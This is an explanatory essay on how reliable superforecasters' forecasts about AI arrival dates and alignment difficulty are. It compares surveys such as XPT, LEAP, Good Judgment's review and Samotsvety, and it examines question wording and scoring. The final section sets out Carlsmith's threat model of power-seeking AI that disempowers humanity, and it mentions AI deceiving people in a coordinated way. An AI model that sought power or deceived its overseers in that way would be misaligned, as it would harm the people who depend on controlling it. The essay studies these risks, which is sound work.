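# How far to trust superforecasters on AI timelines and alignment when they disagree

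## Who superforecasters are and what the two questions ask

Superforecasters are people who finished near the top of large forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about elections, wars, treaties and economies that had an answer within about a year. Since 2022 several organisations have asked them two much longer-range questions: when artificial intelligence will match people at most intellectual work and, less often, how hard it will be to make such AI do what its builders intend, a problem called alignment. Superforecasters disagree on these questions, and their probabilities sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A reader who hears that they put some AI event at, say, 10% will probably take the figure as the view of a skilled group, so the reader needs to know about the disagreement to decide how far to trust it.

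Superforecasters have answered questions of this sort in at least five surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. FRI counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the participants, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of argument between the two groups about threats to humanity, including AI. In 2023 the company Good Judgment Inc. had 21 superforecasters review Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, paid for the review under a $231,000 contract that also covered forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the cognitive work humans do) will arrive. METR, an organisation that measures what AI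 systems can do, ran a small pilot with FRI in 2025.

Two later projects are larger. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run a survey about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 superforecasters took part in the first three waves. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compared economists with several other groups, including 38 superforecasters, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

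| Survey | Year | Superforecasters | Arrival? | Alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT (FRI) | 2022 | 89 | Yes | Not as such; catastrophe and extinction from AI |
| Review of Carlsmith's report (Good Judgment, for Open Philanthropy) | 2023 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot on AI research speed (METR and FRI) | 2025 | 10 | A speed-up before 2029 | No; extreme social events |
| LEAP (FRI) | since 2025 | 60 | Yes | Not in waves 1–3 or 8 |
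| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 2025–26 | 38 | Scenarios for 2030 | No |

Only one row has a plain "yes" in the last column, so most of the evidence about superforecasters' views on alignment itself, rather than on the disasters that might follow if it fails, comes from 21 people in one year.

### How a person becomes a superforecaster

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), several of whom belonged to the team, describe it in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Thousands of volunteers gave the team over a million probability estimates for more than 500 events. One early question was who would become president of Russia in 2012.

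The tournament scored forecasters with the Brier score, which adds up, over every possible outcome, the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, the worst possible score is 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5 each time. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they actually believe, because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

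After the first year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, sixty people, into five teams of twelve. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the second year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that this did not happen. On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. Some of that gap must come from teamwork rather than individual ability, because the superforecasters had equally good teammates, and ordinary teams also beat ordinary individuals.

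Murphy and colleagues count as superforecasters both those who reached the top 2% in any one year of the IARPA tournament and those whom Good Judgment later recruited from Good Judgment Open, its public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament, many of them more than a decade ago. Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the company considers recruits from the site only after they have forecast on at least 100 questions. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also lists good comments and collegiality as requirements, so selection involves a little human judgement as well as scores. "Superforecaster" is also a trademark, and Hatch objects to its use for other strong forecasters, such as the "Pros" at the rival site Metaculus.

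### How far ahead the skill reaches

Questions in the first two tournament years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a later study, covers a similar time range. It compares forecasts that superforecasters and the public made on the same day for the same 108 questions. Good Judgment had posted these questions both to its superforecasters and on its public site, and they stayed open for 214 days on average. The superforecasters' average error was 0.166, and the public's was 0.259. The superforecasters' error 300 days before the answer was smaller than the public's at 30 days. The study is a white paper from a company that sells superforecasters' work, but the same-day comparison is fair because neither group could use later news than the other.

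Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) summarize the selection method in three steps: start with thousands of forecasters, pose at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Nobody can use this method with the AI questions that matter most, because they resolve too late. Carlsmith's premises run to 2070, and LEAP's question about AGI runs to 2100. It is an open empirical question whether skill at forecasting 300 days ahead carries over to 30 years, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

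The way superforecasters work may also differ. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls discussion and updating essential to the method, and in Karvetski's data each superforecaster made almost 11 forecasts per question, changing them by under four percentage points at a time. The XPT kept the discussion. LEAP mostly collects individual answers rather than using the team process that produced the tournament record. Its superforecasters do work carefully, with the median one spending 90 minutes on a survey of five or six questions.

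### "Will it arrive soon?"

A question about AI timelines needs a date and a threshold for what counts as arrival, and the wording of the threshold can change the answer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on LEAP's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet the first definition but not the second if it outperformed 90% of professionals in every such occupation but didn't match the best. It could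 also meet the second but not the first if it fell short in a single occupation.

LEAP also asked in two steps. Panelists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year this would happen, assuming it does. The year is easy to misread without the probability. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it does, gives it only a 30% chance of arriving by 2050.

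Other surveys use different thresholds. METR's pilot asked whether "effective compute" would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold gain. The superforecasters in the pilot disagreed about whether such a speed-up would imply AGI, so a forecast of the speed-up can't be used as a forecast of AGI.

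Even a carefully defined question can produce a forecast about something other than what the reader cares about. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027, largely because the prize rules require two years to pass after publication. But Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP paper, warns that a loose question can yield "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

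### "Will it be aligned?"

A question about alignment is conditional: if people build AI of a certain power, will it behave well? GJ Open voids a conditional question when the condition isn't met, so forecasters get no score for it. The same would apply here, so anyone who expects no such AI this century can give any answer about its alignment without much fear of being proved wrong.

Even if the AI does arrive, there is no agreed observation that would settle whether alignment was hard. Carlsmith's report is about APS systems, his term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (roughly, AI that can do powerful things, makes plans towards goals, and understands what having power over people would bring). His claim of alignment difficulty is that it would be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do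 but are still attractive to deploy. If all went well, that might mean alignment was easy, or that it was very hard and people did the work. A panel of judges could vote on it, as LEAP's panel will vote on AGI, but the judges would have to estimate how hard it would have been to build systems that nobody built.

Alignment difficulty, AI takeover and human extinction are also separate forecasts. In Carlsmith's argument, alignment difficulty is the third of six premises. The last three are that failures have a high impact, that humanity then loses control, and that this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. A hypothetical forecaster who assumes that APS systems arrive might give a 60% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that AI takes control if it is, and a 25% chance that humanity dies out if AI takes control. Along this path, her forecast is 12% for takeover and 3% for extinction,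 and a report on "AI risk" might quote either of these or the 60%.

The outcomes behind these figures also need not fit inside one another. Humanity could go extinct because someone used an obedient AI to design a pathogen, which would not be an alignment failure in the technical sense. And the question that Open Philanthropy commissioned covered both extinction and AGI permanently curtailing humanity's potential, so the probability given should be at least as high as for extinction alone.

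### Reading a panel's numbers

Suppose five forecasters give the chance of an event as 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here from 5% to 40% (ways of calculating it vary slightly for a group this small). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

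| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

This scale puts 50% at zero and spreads out small probabilities. If the first forecaster went down from 1% to 0.1%, her probability would change by less than one percentage point, but her log-odds would fall from −4.60 to −6.91, as large a change as going from 50% to 91%. The difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 matters for a question about extinction, but it barely affects the Brier score. If the event does not happen, 1% scores 0.0002 and 0.1% scores 0.000002, and either penalty is too small to noticeably change an average over a year's questions. A good tournament record is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell those two probabilities apart. Mellers and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter that the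 Good Judgment Project's most successful method of combining forecasts used log-odds.

The panel's spread, meaning how far apart the five answers are, is about 0.3 when measured by standard deviation. On ordinary geopolitical questions, Karvetski found an average standard deviation of 0.046 among superforecasters on the same day, but many of those questions were probably close to settled, which leaves little room to differ.

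Spread is distinct from the uncertainty that each person states. Five forecasters who all answer 50% to a yes-or-no question have no spread, though each is as unsure as possible. Both can be measured for dates and quantities in LEAP, where each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, meaning the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Five people might all name 2045 as their median year for AGI and each allow a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2070. Another five might name years in five different decades, each sure of their answer to within two years. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation in the forecasts of LEAP's experts came from disagreement between people and 49% from each person's own uncertainty. They give no such figure for the superforecasters.

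## What superforecasters have forecast about when advanced AI arrives

The most recent forecasts come from the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median year of 2047 for that agreement. The median expert also gave 80%, with a median year of 2050. AGI here means an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

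A forecaster who gave both of the superforecasters' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). FRI's post doesn't give quartiles for the superforecasters' timelines, but it does for the experts'. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. On those figures, someone who gives AGI an 80% chance overall would reach a 50% chance in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. If the superforecasters' distribution has a similar shape, they would reach 50% in the mid-2050s.

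The years 2039 and 2065 reflect a typical expert's own uncertainty, not how much experts disagreed with each other. The superforecasters' median of 2047 doesn't show how much they disagreed with each other either.

### What has changed since 2025

FRI surveys the same people every month and plans to continue through 2028, so LEAP can track how their views change. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, alongside the 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues report that 47% of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

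In Wave 1, in summer 2025, FRI asked panelists how important AI will have become by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 (of the century), agriculture is a 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans is a 10 (of the epoch). Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives that person's expected level.

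FRI repeated the question in Wave 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. The level that most superforecasters considered most likely changed from "decade" in 2025, chosen by 38% of them, to "century" in 2026, chosen by 43%. On average they now put 34% on level 8, 23% on level 9 and 8.5% on level 10, which adds up to about a two-thirds chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity did.

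This is better evidence of a change than any comparison of AGI dates, because the people and the question stayed the same. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The scale measures impact rather than capability, so someone could expect AGI in 2035 and still choose a low level because they think businesses will be slow to use it.

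Superforecasters' views have also shifted relative to experts'. In the first three waves the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. In Wave 8, superforecasters expected AGI sooner than experts did. They also expected an earlier date for a much nearer milestone, the first AI model to reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median for that milestone was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Some of this shift may be superforecasters catching up, since they were among the groups that had most underestimated recent progress, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

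The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. It includes no new forecast of when AGI will arrive, so 2047 is still the date to compare with earlier surveys.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had worked in teams through four stages of discussion. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants with good reasons for an unusual view had an incentive to explain them.

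*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with FRI, reports forecasts on two questions about when advanced AI will arrive. One is when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the experts' were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

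The other question set four tests that a single system must pass:

- It can reliably get through a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it.
- It answers questions well across many fields.
- It does well on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median year for the arrival of what Hadshar calls "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, which reflects the uncertainty they stated, not the spread among their forecasts.

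These numbers come from fewer people than the size of the tournament suggests. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, depending on the year, and 32 to 34 answered the four-test question. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, five of whom specialised in the subject, so replacing a few of them could have changed the experts' median a lot.

The teams' written summaries show some of the disagreement behind the medians. One team reported that a few members, extrapolating from the models of the past year or two, had a median date within ten years. Others on the team expected a much longer wait, pointing out that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and had repeatedly failed to foresee the obstacles. Members of another team thought that current research was a dead end and that AGI would need something better than deep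 learning, the method behind all the recent systems.

Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI sent the participants a follow-up survey, and 78 superforecasters replied. Their median forecast was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI means that cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or that AI transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which FRI defined as world output in one year exceeding 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. The experts gave 25% for AGI and 16% for transformative AI. Participants didn't discuss their answers with a team this time, and FRI offered no reward for accuracy, so they may have thought less carefully about these forecasts than about those in the tournament.

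### Good Judgment's panel

Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, whose first premise is that building APS systems will be possible and financially feasible by 2070. In September 2022, before discussing it with each other, the 21 reviewers gave this premise probabilities from 5% to 91.5%. The median was 67.5%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 35% to 90%.

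The panel's 21 reviewers disagreed widely, so 67.5% is a poor summary of their views. Five gave 20% or less, nine gave 80% or more, and only five gave answers between 50% and 75%. The standard deviation is about 0.3, more than six times the average that Karvetski found among superforecasters on ordinary geopolitical questions. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the split. The ten reviewers whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave answers from 9% to 91.5%, and the other eleven gave answers from 5% to 90%.

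Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. By the last round of updates, in May 2023, the median for APS systems had risen to 80%. The discussion may not explain the rise, because the newcomers may have been more optimistic about AI progress, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime.

The enlarged panel also forecast AGI directly, with medians of 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 2100 figure is well below the 74.8% chance that the XPT's superforecasters had given of Bostrom affirming by then that AGI exists.

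### Samotsvety, a team that follows AI more closely

Samotsvety is a small forecasting team that recruited mostly people with strong records on GJ Open. Only a few members are superforecasters in the strict sense, so its forecasts can't substitute for those of a superforecaster panel. They are still a useful comparison because they come from people with similar skills who had spent more time on AI. Most members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the team had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings.

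Samotsvety (2023) published forecasts from eight members, who met on 21 January 2023. They defined AGI as a machine that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges are trying to unmask it. The machine competes against a person who has more general knowledge than 95% of the population and access to experts. The mean probabilities of AGI were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Three months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had put the probability of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050.

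| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

The members agree far more than Good Judgment's reviewers did. The standard deviation of the members' forecasts is 0.07 for 2030, 0.11 for 2050 and 0.09 for 2100. F1 is among the most confident that AGI will arrive by 2030 but among the less confident that it will arrive by 2100, partly because F1 allows for catastrophes that would prevent AGI from ever arriving.

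It is less clear how much comfort to take from this agreement. Samotsvety warns that the members who chose to take part may have been those who find AI important, and that its track record comes mostly from questions resolving within 12 months. Its members had also talked to each other before giving their numbers, unlike Good Judgment's 21 forecasters.

Samotsvety's forecasts were also changing quickly. Its previous public estimate was a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, or by late 2042. In January 2023, the average year by which members gave AGI a 50% chance was 2041. Samotsvety describes the older forecasts as "a bit lower", but going from 32% to about 50% roughly doubles the odds. Samotsvety says its members had thought more about the arguments and spent more time with new AI systems. They now relied less on Laplace's law and similar rules, which estimate the chance of a first success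 from how long people have tried without one.

### The answers together

Every forecaster's own number is available for Good Judgment's first round and for Samotsvety, so the last column has entries only for those two.

| Survey | Asked | n | Threshold | Median | Spread between forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | From a panel of about 60 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; 2047 if so | – |
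| Good Judgment, last round | May 2023 | The 21 reviewers and later joiners | AGI exists | 12% by 2043; 40% by 2070; 60% by 2100 | – |
| Good Judgment, last round | May 2023 | As above | APS systems are feasible | 80% by 2070 | – |
| Good Judgment, first round | September 2022 | 21 | APS systems are feasible | 67.5% by 2070 | 5% to 91.5%; middle half 35% to 90% |
| Samotsvety (mostly not superforecasters) | January 2023 | 8 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test | Means: 31% by 2030; 63% by 2050; 81% by 2100 | 20% to 40%; 44% to 75%; 67% to 93% |
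| XPT follow-up | November 2022–February 2023 | 78 | Cheap AI can replace all human labour, or has an equal effect | 13% by 2070 | – |
| XPT follow-up | As above | 78 | World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | – |
| XPT | October 2022 | 27–32 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030; 20.5% by 2050; 74.8% by 2100 | – |
| XPT | October 2022 | 32–34 | One system passes four tests | 2060 | – |

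The table suggests that superforecasters have probably brought their dates forward to some extent. In 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, and in 2026 their answers imply roughly 40% by 2047, although LEAP's threshold doesn't look any easier to meet than Bostrom's approval. The forecasts for the end of the century rose only from 74.8% to 80%, so most of the change is in whether they expect AGI in the first or second half of the century. But the two panels contain different people, and the size of the shift depends on how similar the two thresholds are.

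### How wording moves the answers

Within about eight months of each other, panels of superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, 13% and 40% for AGI under two definitions, and 80% for APS systems. A newspaper could report any of these as the chance of "advanced AI by 2070".

Much of this variation is reasonable. The same Good Judgment panel gave 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI, a sixfold difference in odds (4 to 1 versus 2 to 3). But the APS forecast only requires that such systems be feasible, whereas the AGI forecast requires that AGI exist. A system could also plan, understand power and do some important tasks very well while still falling short of people at many others. Someone can therefore consistently hold that APS systems are likely to be feasible by 2070 and that AGI is not likely to exist by then.

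The XPT's answers about AGI are harder to reconcile. A straight line between the tournament's medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2070 that AGI exists. The follow-up survey found a 13% chance of AGI by then, but it set a higher bar by requiring AI to replace all human labour cheaply, which should account for part of the gap. The panels also differed, since about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the follow-up. Hadshar found that those who answered both surveys had given almost the same Bostrom medians as the full group, so the people who skipped the follow-up hadn't distorted the comparison. But the other 50 or so follow-up respondents, who had given no forecast about Bostrom, may have been more sceptical from the start.

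One inconsistency can't be explained that way. The follow-up survey also asked whether world output would exceed the same 115% mark by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. The superforecasters' median was 3%, lower than the 3.8% they had given for 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. If every forecaster had followed this rule, the medians would have too, so some must have broken it, assuming the same 78 people answered both questions. The experts' medians were further apart, at 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. The phrase "transformative AI" may have made forecasters imagine a vivid way for the growth to happen, while the question about output alone made them think of the past two centuries of much slower growth.

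FRI found another gap by asking superforecasters about factors that affect when advanced AI arrives, instead of asking for the date directly. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when someone will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Hadshar replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' XPT answers, and the model then gave a chance of transformative AI of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 61% by 2100.

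The 35% is about nine times the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when FRI asked them directly. The calculation keeps Cotra's estimate of how much computing power is necessary, which a superforecaster might well reject, so it doesn't show that they thought transformative AI by 2070 was more likely than they said. Affordable computing power also doesn't guarantee a working system, let alone 15% growth. Still, a reader who accepts Cotra's estimate could combine it with the superforecasters' views on the other inputs and get a much higher number than their direct forecast.

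### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Some of LEAP's most widely repeated results are probabilities of scenarios rather than arrival dates. In Wave 1, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. FRI first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

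FRI actually asked panelists to predict what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Their answers are forecasts of vote shares, which can be very different from probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

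Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 10% of the panel to say "rapid" anyway. She should then expect an average vote share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. That is her best answer if FRI scores by squared error, as titotal says it does. If FRI scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the most likely case. So the same belief about AI can produce an answer of 23%, 28% or 10%, depending on whether she thinks the question asks for her own probability or the panel's vote share, and on how she thinks FRI will score it.

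Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey, and the description of the question is three and a half pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, has admitted that he misread it. Nobody knows how many others misread it too, so the answers are hard to correct.

FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended asking experts to predict the panel's choice. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so FRI couldn't score a direct question. Ezra Karger, one of the LEAP authors, added that a panelist who will always say "rapid" can still usefully predict what his peers will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report, since each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

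The point about scoring is good, but it supports asking both questions rather than only the one about votes. As titotal notes, a panelist who expects a 50% vote for "rapid" might think that rapid progress has a 50% chance, or that the panel will answer at random whatever happens. Wave 8's question about AGI avoids the worst of this ambiguity because FRI asked for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still measures a belief about AI together with a belief about the panel. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks experts will argue about it for a decade should answer 2050.

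Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem with vote shares, also objects to the scenarios. In the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thinks there is less than a one in a thousand chance of all this happening by the end of 2030, and notes that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. If the slowest option already assumes fast progress, panelists who expect very little have no option that matches their view, and the others may take it as a sign of how much progress is normal to expect.

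A LEAP author replied that panelists choose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Some panelists had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. The author added that other LEAP questions, such as the Richter scale question, cover a wider range of outcomes.

The reply addresses the logic of the answer options but not the hint. If someone picks "slow" because it is the least extreme option, FRI learns only that they expect roughly that much progress or less. The complaint that slow progress had already happened makes some sense, because the scenario combines skills that improve at different rates. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks of about three hours with 80% success, which is relevant to the freelance jobs but not to the dishwasher.

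Later work fixes the first problem but not the second. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* used very similar scenarios but asked people directly for the probability of each. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability, while LEAP's average expert had expected 72% of panelists to choose one of those two. These were different groups at different times, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. Wave 9 then asked for other forecasts conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios, and FRI's summary describes AI in the slow scenario as "merely a capable assistant to human workers". Readers who see only that phrase probably won't realize that the scenario includes robots.

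## What superforecasters have forecast about alignment

The direct evidence of how hard superforecasters think alignment will be comes from Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The panel put the chance that alignment will be difficult at 58%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Yet it put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 1%, compared with his 5%. Other surveys have asked superforecasters how much harm AI will do, which depends only partly on alignment.

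### How Good Judgment ran the review

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding. There is little sign that its funding biased the result toward his estimate, since the panel's overall probability was a fifth of his.

The 21 reviewers first worked alone, giving a probability for each premise and for catastrophe overall. They also wrote reviews of the argument, 17 of which Good Judgment published. Another 12 superforecasters then joined for a team discussion. The panel's final figure for each question is the median of everyone's latest forecast in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

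### The six premises

Carlsmith's six premises are all about the world by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 58% is therefore the chance that alignment is hard if APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them.

| Premise | Claim | Panel, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
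| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
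| 6. Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Overall | All six are true | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The third premise compares two kinds of difficulty. A bridge that survives any storm is much harder to build than one that merely looks sound, but engineers routinely build the first kind. Similarly, a forecaster could be certain that alignment is "much harder" in Carlsmith's sense and still expect AI companies to do the extra work. The 58% therefore applies to the comparison, not to whether alignment will fail, and the review had no question about whether anyone will have solved alignment by a given date.

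The reviewers also had some trouble with the definitions. One gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", part of what makes something an APS system, could mean two things. When the reviewers worked alone, their answers on alignment difficulty ranged from 5% to 100%, so the median of 58% from the later rounds doesn't represent a consensus.

### Harder to align, but less likely to end in catastrophe

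Multiplying the panel's median probabilities down the table gives a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, about twice Carlsmith's 21%. After the fourth premise, the results are close, at 10% for the panel and 14% for Carlsmith. But the panel's medians imply about a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power to misaligned AI by 2070, while Carlsmith's answers imply a little over 5%.

The panel's medians imply that misaligned AI is nearly as likely to do a trillion dollars of damage as Carlsmith thought, but much less likely to then take over. Their estimates for disempowerment alone differ by a factor of eight. Multiplying the panel's medians for the first four premises by Carlsmith's estimates for the last two gives about 4%, close to his overall estimate of 5%.

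Carlsmith had earlier collected reviews from 12 other people, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, who answered nearly the same survey. Their median for alignment difficulty was 57.5%, almost the same as the superforecasters' final figure. (This median leaves out one reviewer who gave no number and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered 95% to a slightly different version of the premise. Including Soares would raise it to 65%.) But their median for disempowerment was 50%, compared with the superforecasters' 5%. These 12 people weren't a random sample of experts, and several had careers in AI risk. Still, the comparison suggests that superforecasters' low forecasts of catastrophe don't come from thinking that alignment is easy.

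Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the 12 earlier reviewers and not a member of the superforecaster panel, argued that alignment could be hard and a takeover still unlikely. He gave 65% to high-impact failures but only 20% to disempowerment, because he thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily. He expected many groups to have powerful AI, so the rest of the world would not be helpless against any single system. Defenders could improve their computer security, control access to computing power and use other AI systems. He made exceptions for AI that improves explosively fast and for systems that deceive people in a coordinated way over a long period.

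An anonymous reviewer among the 12 expected people to stop the problem even earlier, because developers would learn from smaller accidents what was wrong before a large one happened. This reviewer put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 80%, but the probability of high-impact failures at only 10%.

Teams in the XPT wrote down similar arguments. Some participants thought people would recognise the danger of giving AI control over critical systems and refuse to do it, or that regulation would work. One team noted that an AI trying to capture chip supply chains, mines and robot factories would probably meet armed resistance from the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear powers. Others replied that people will hand over control because doing so is much more efficient, and that they may have little chance to take it back if AI improves suddenly.

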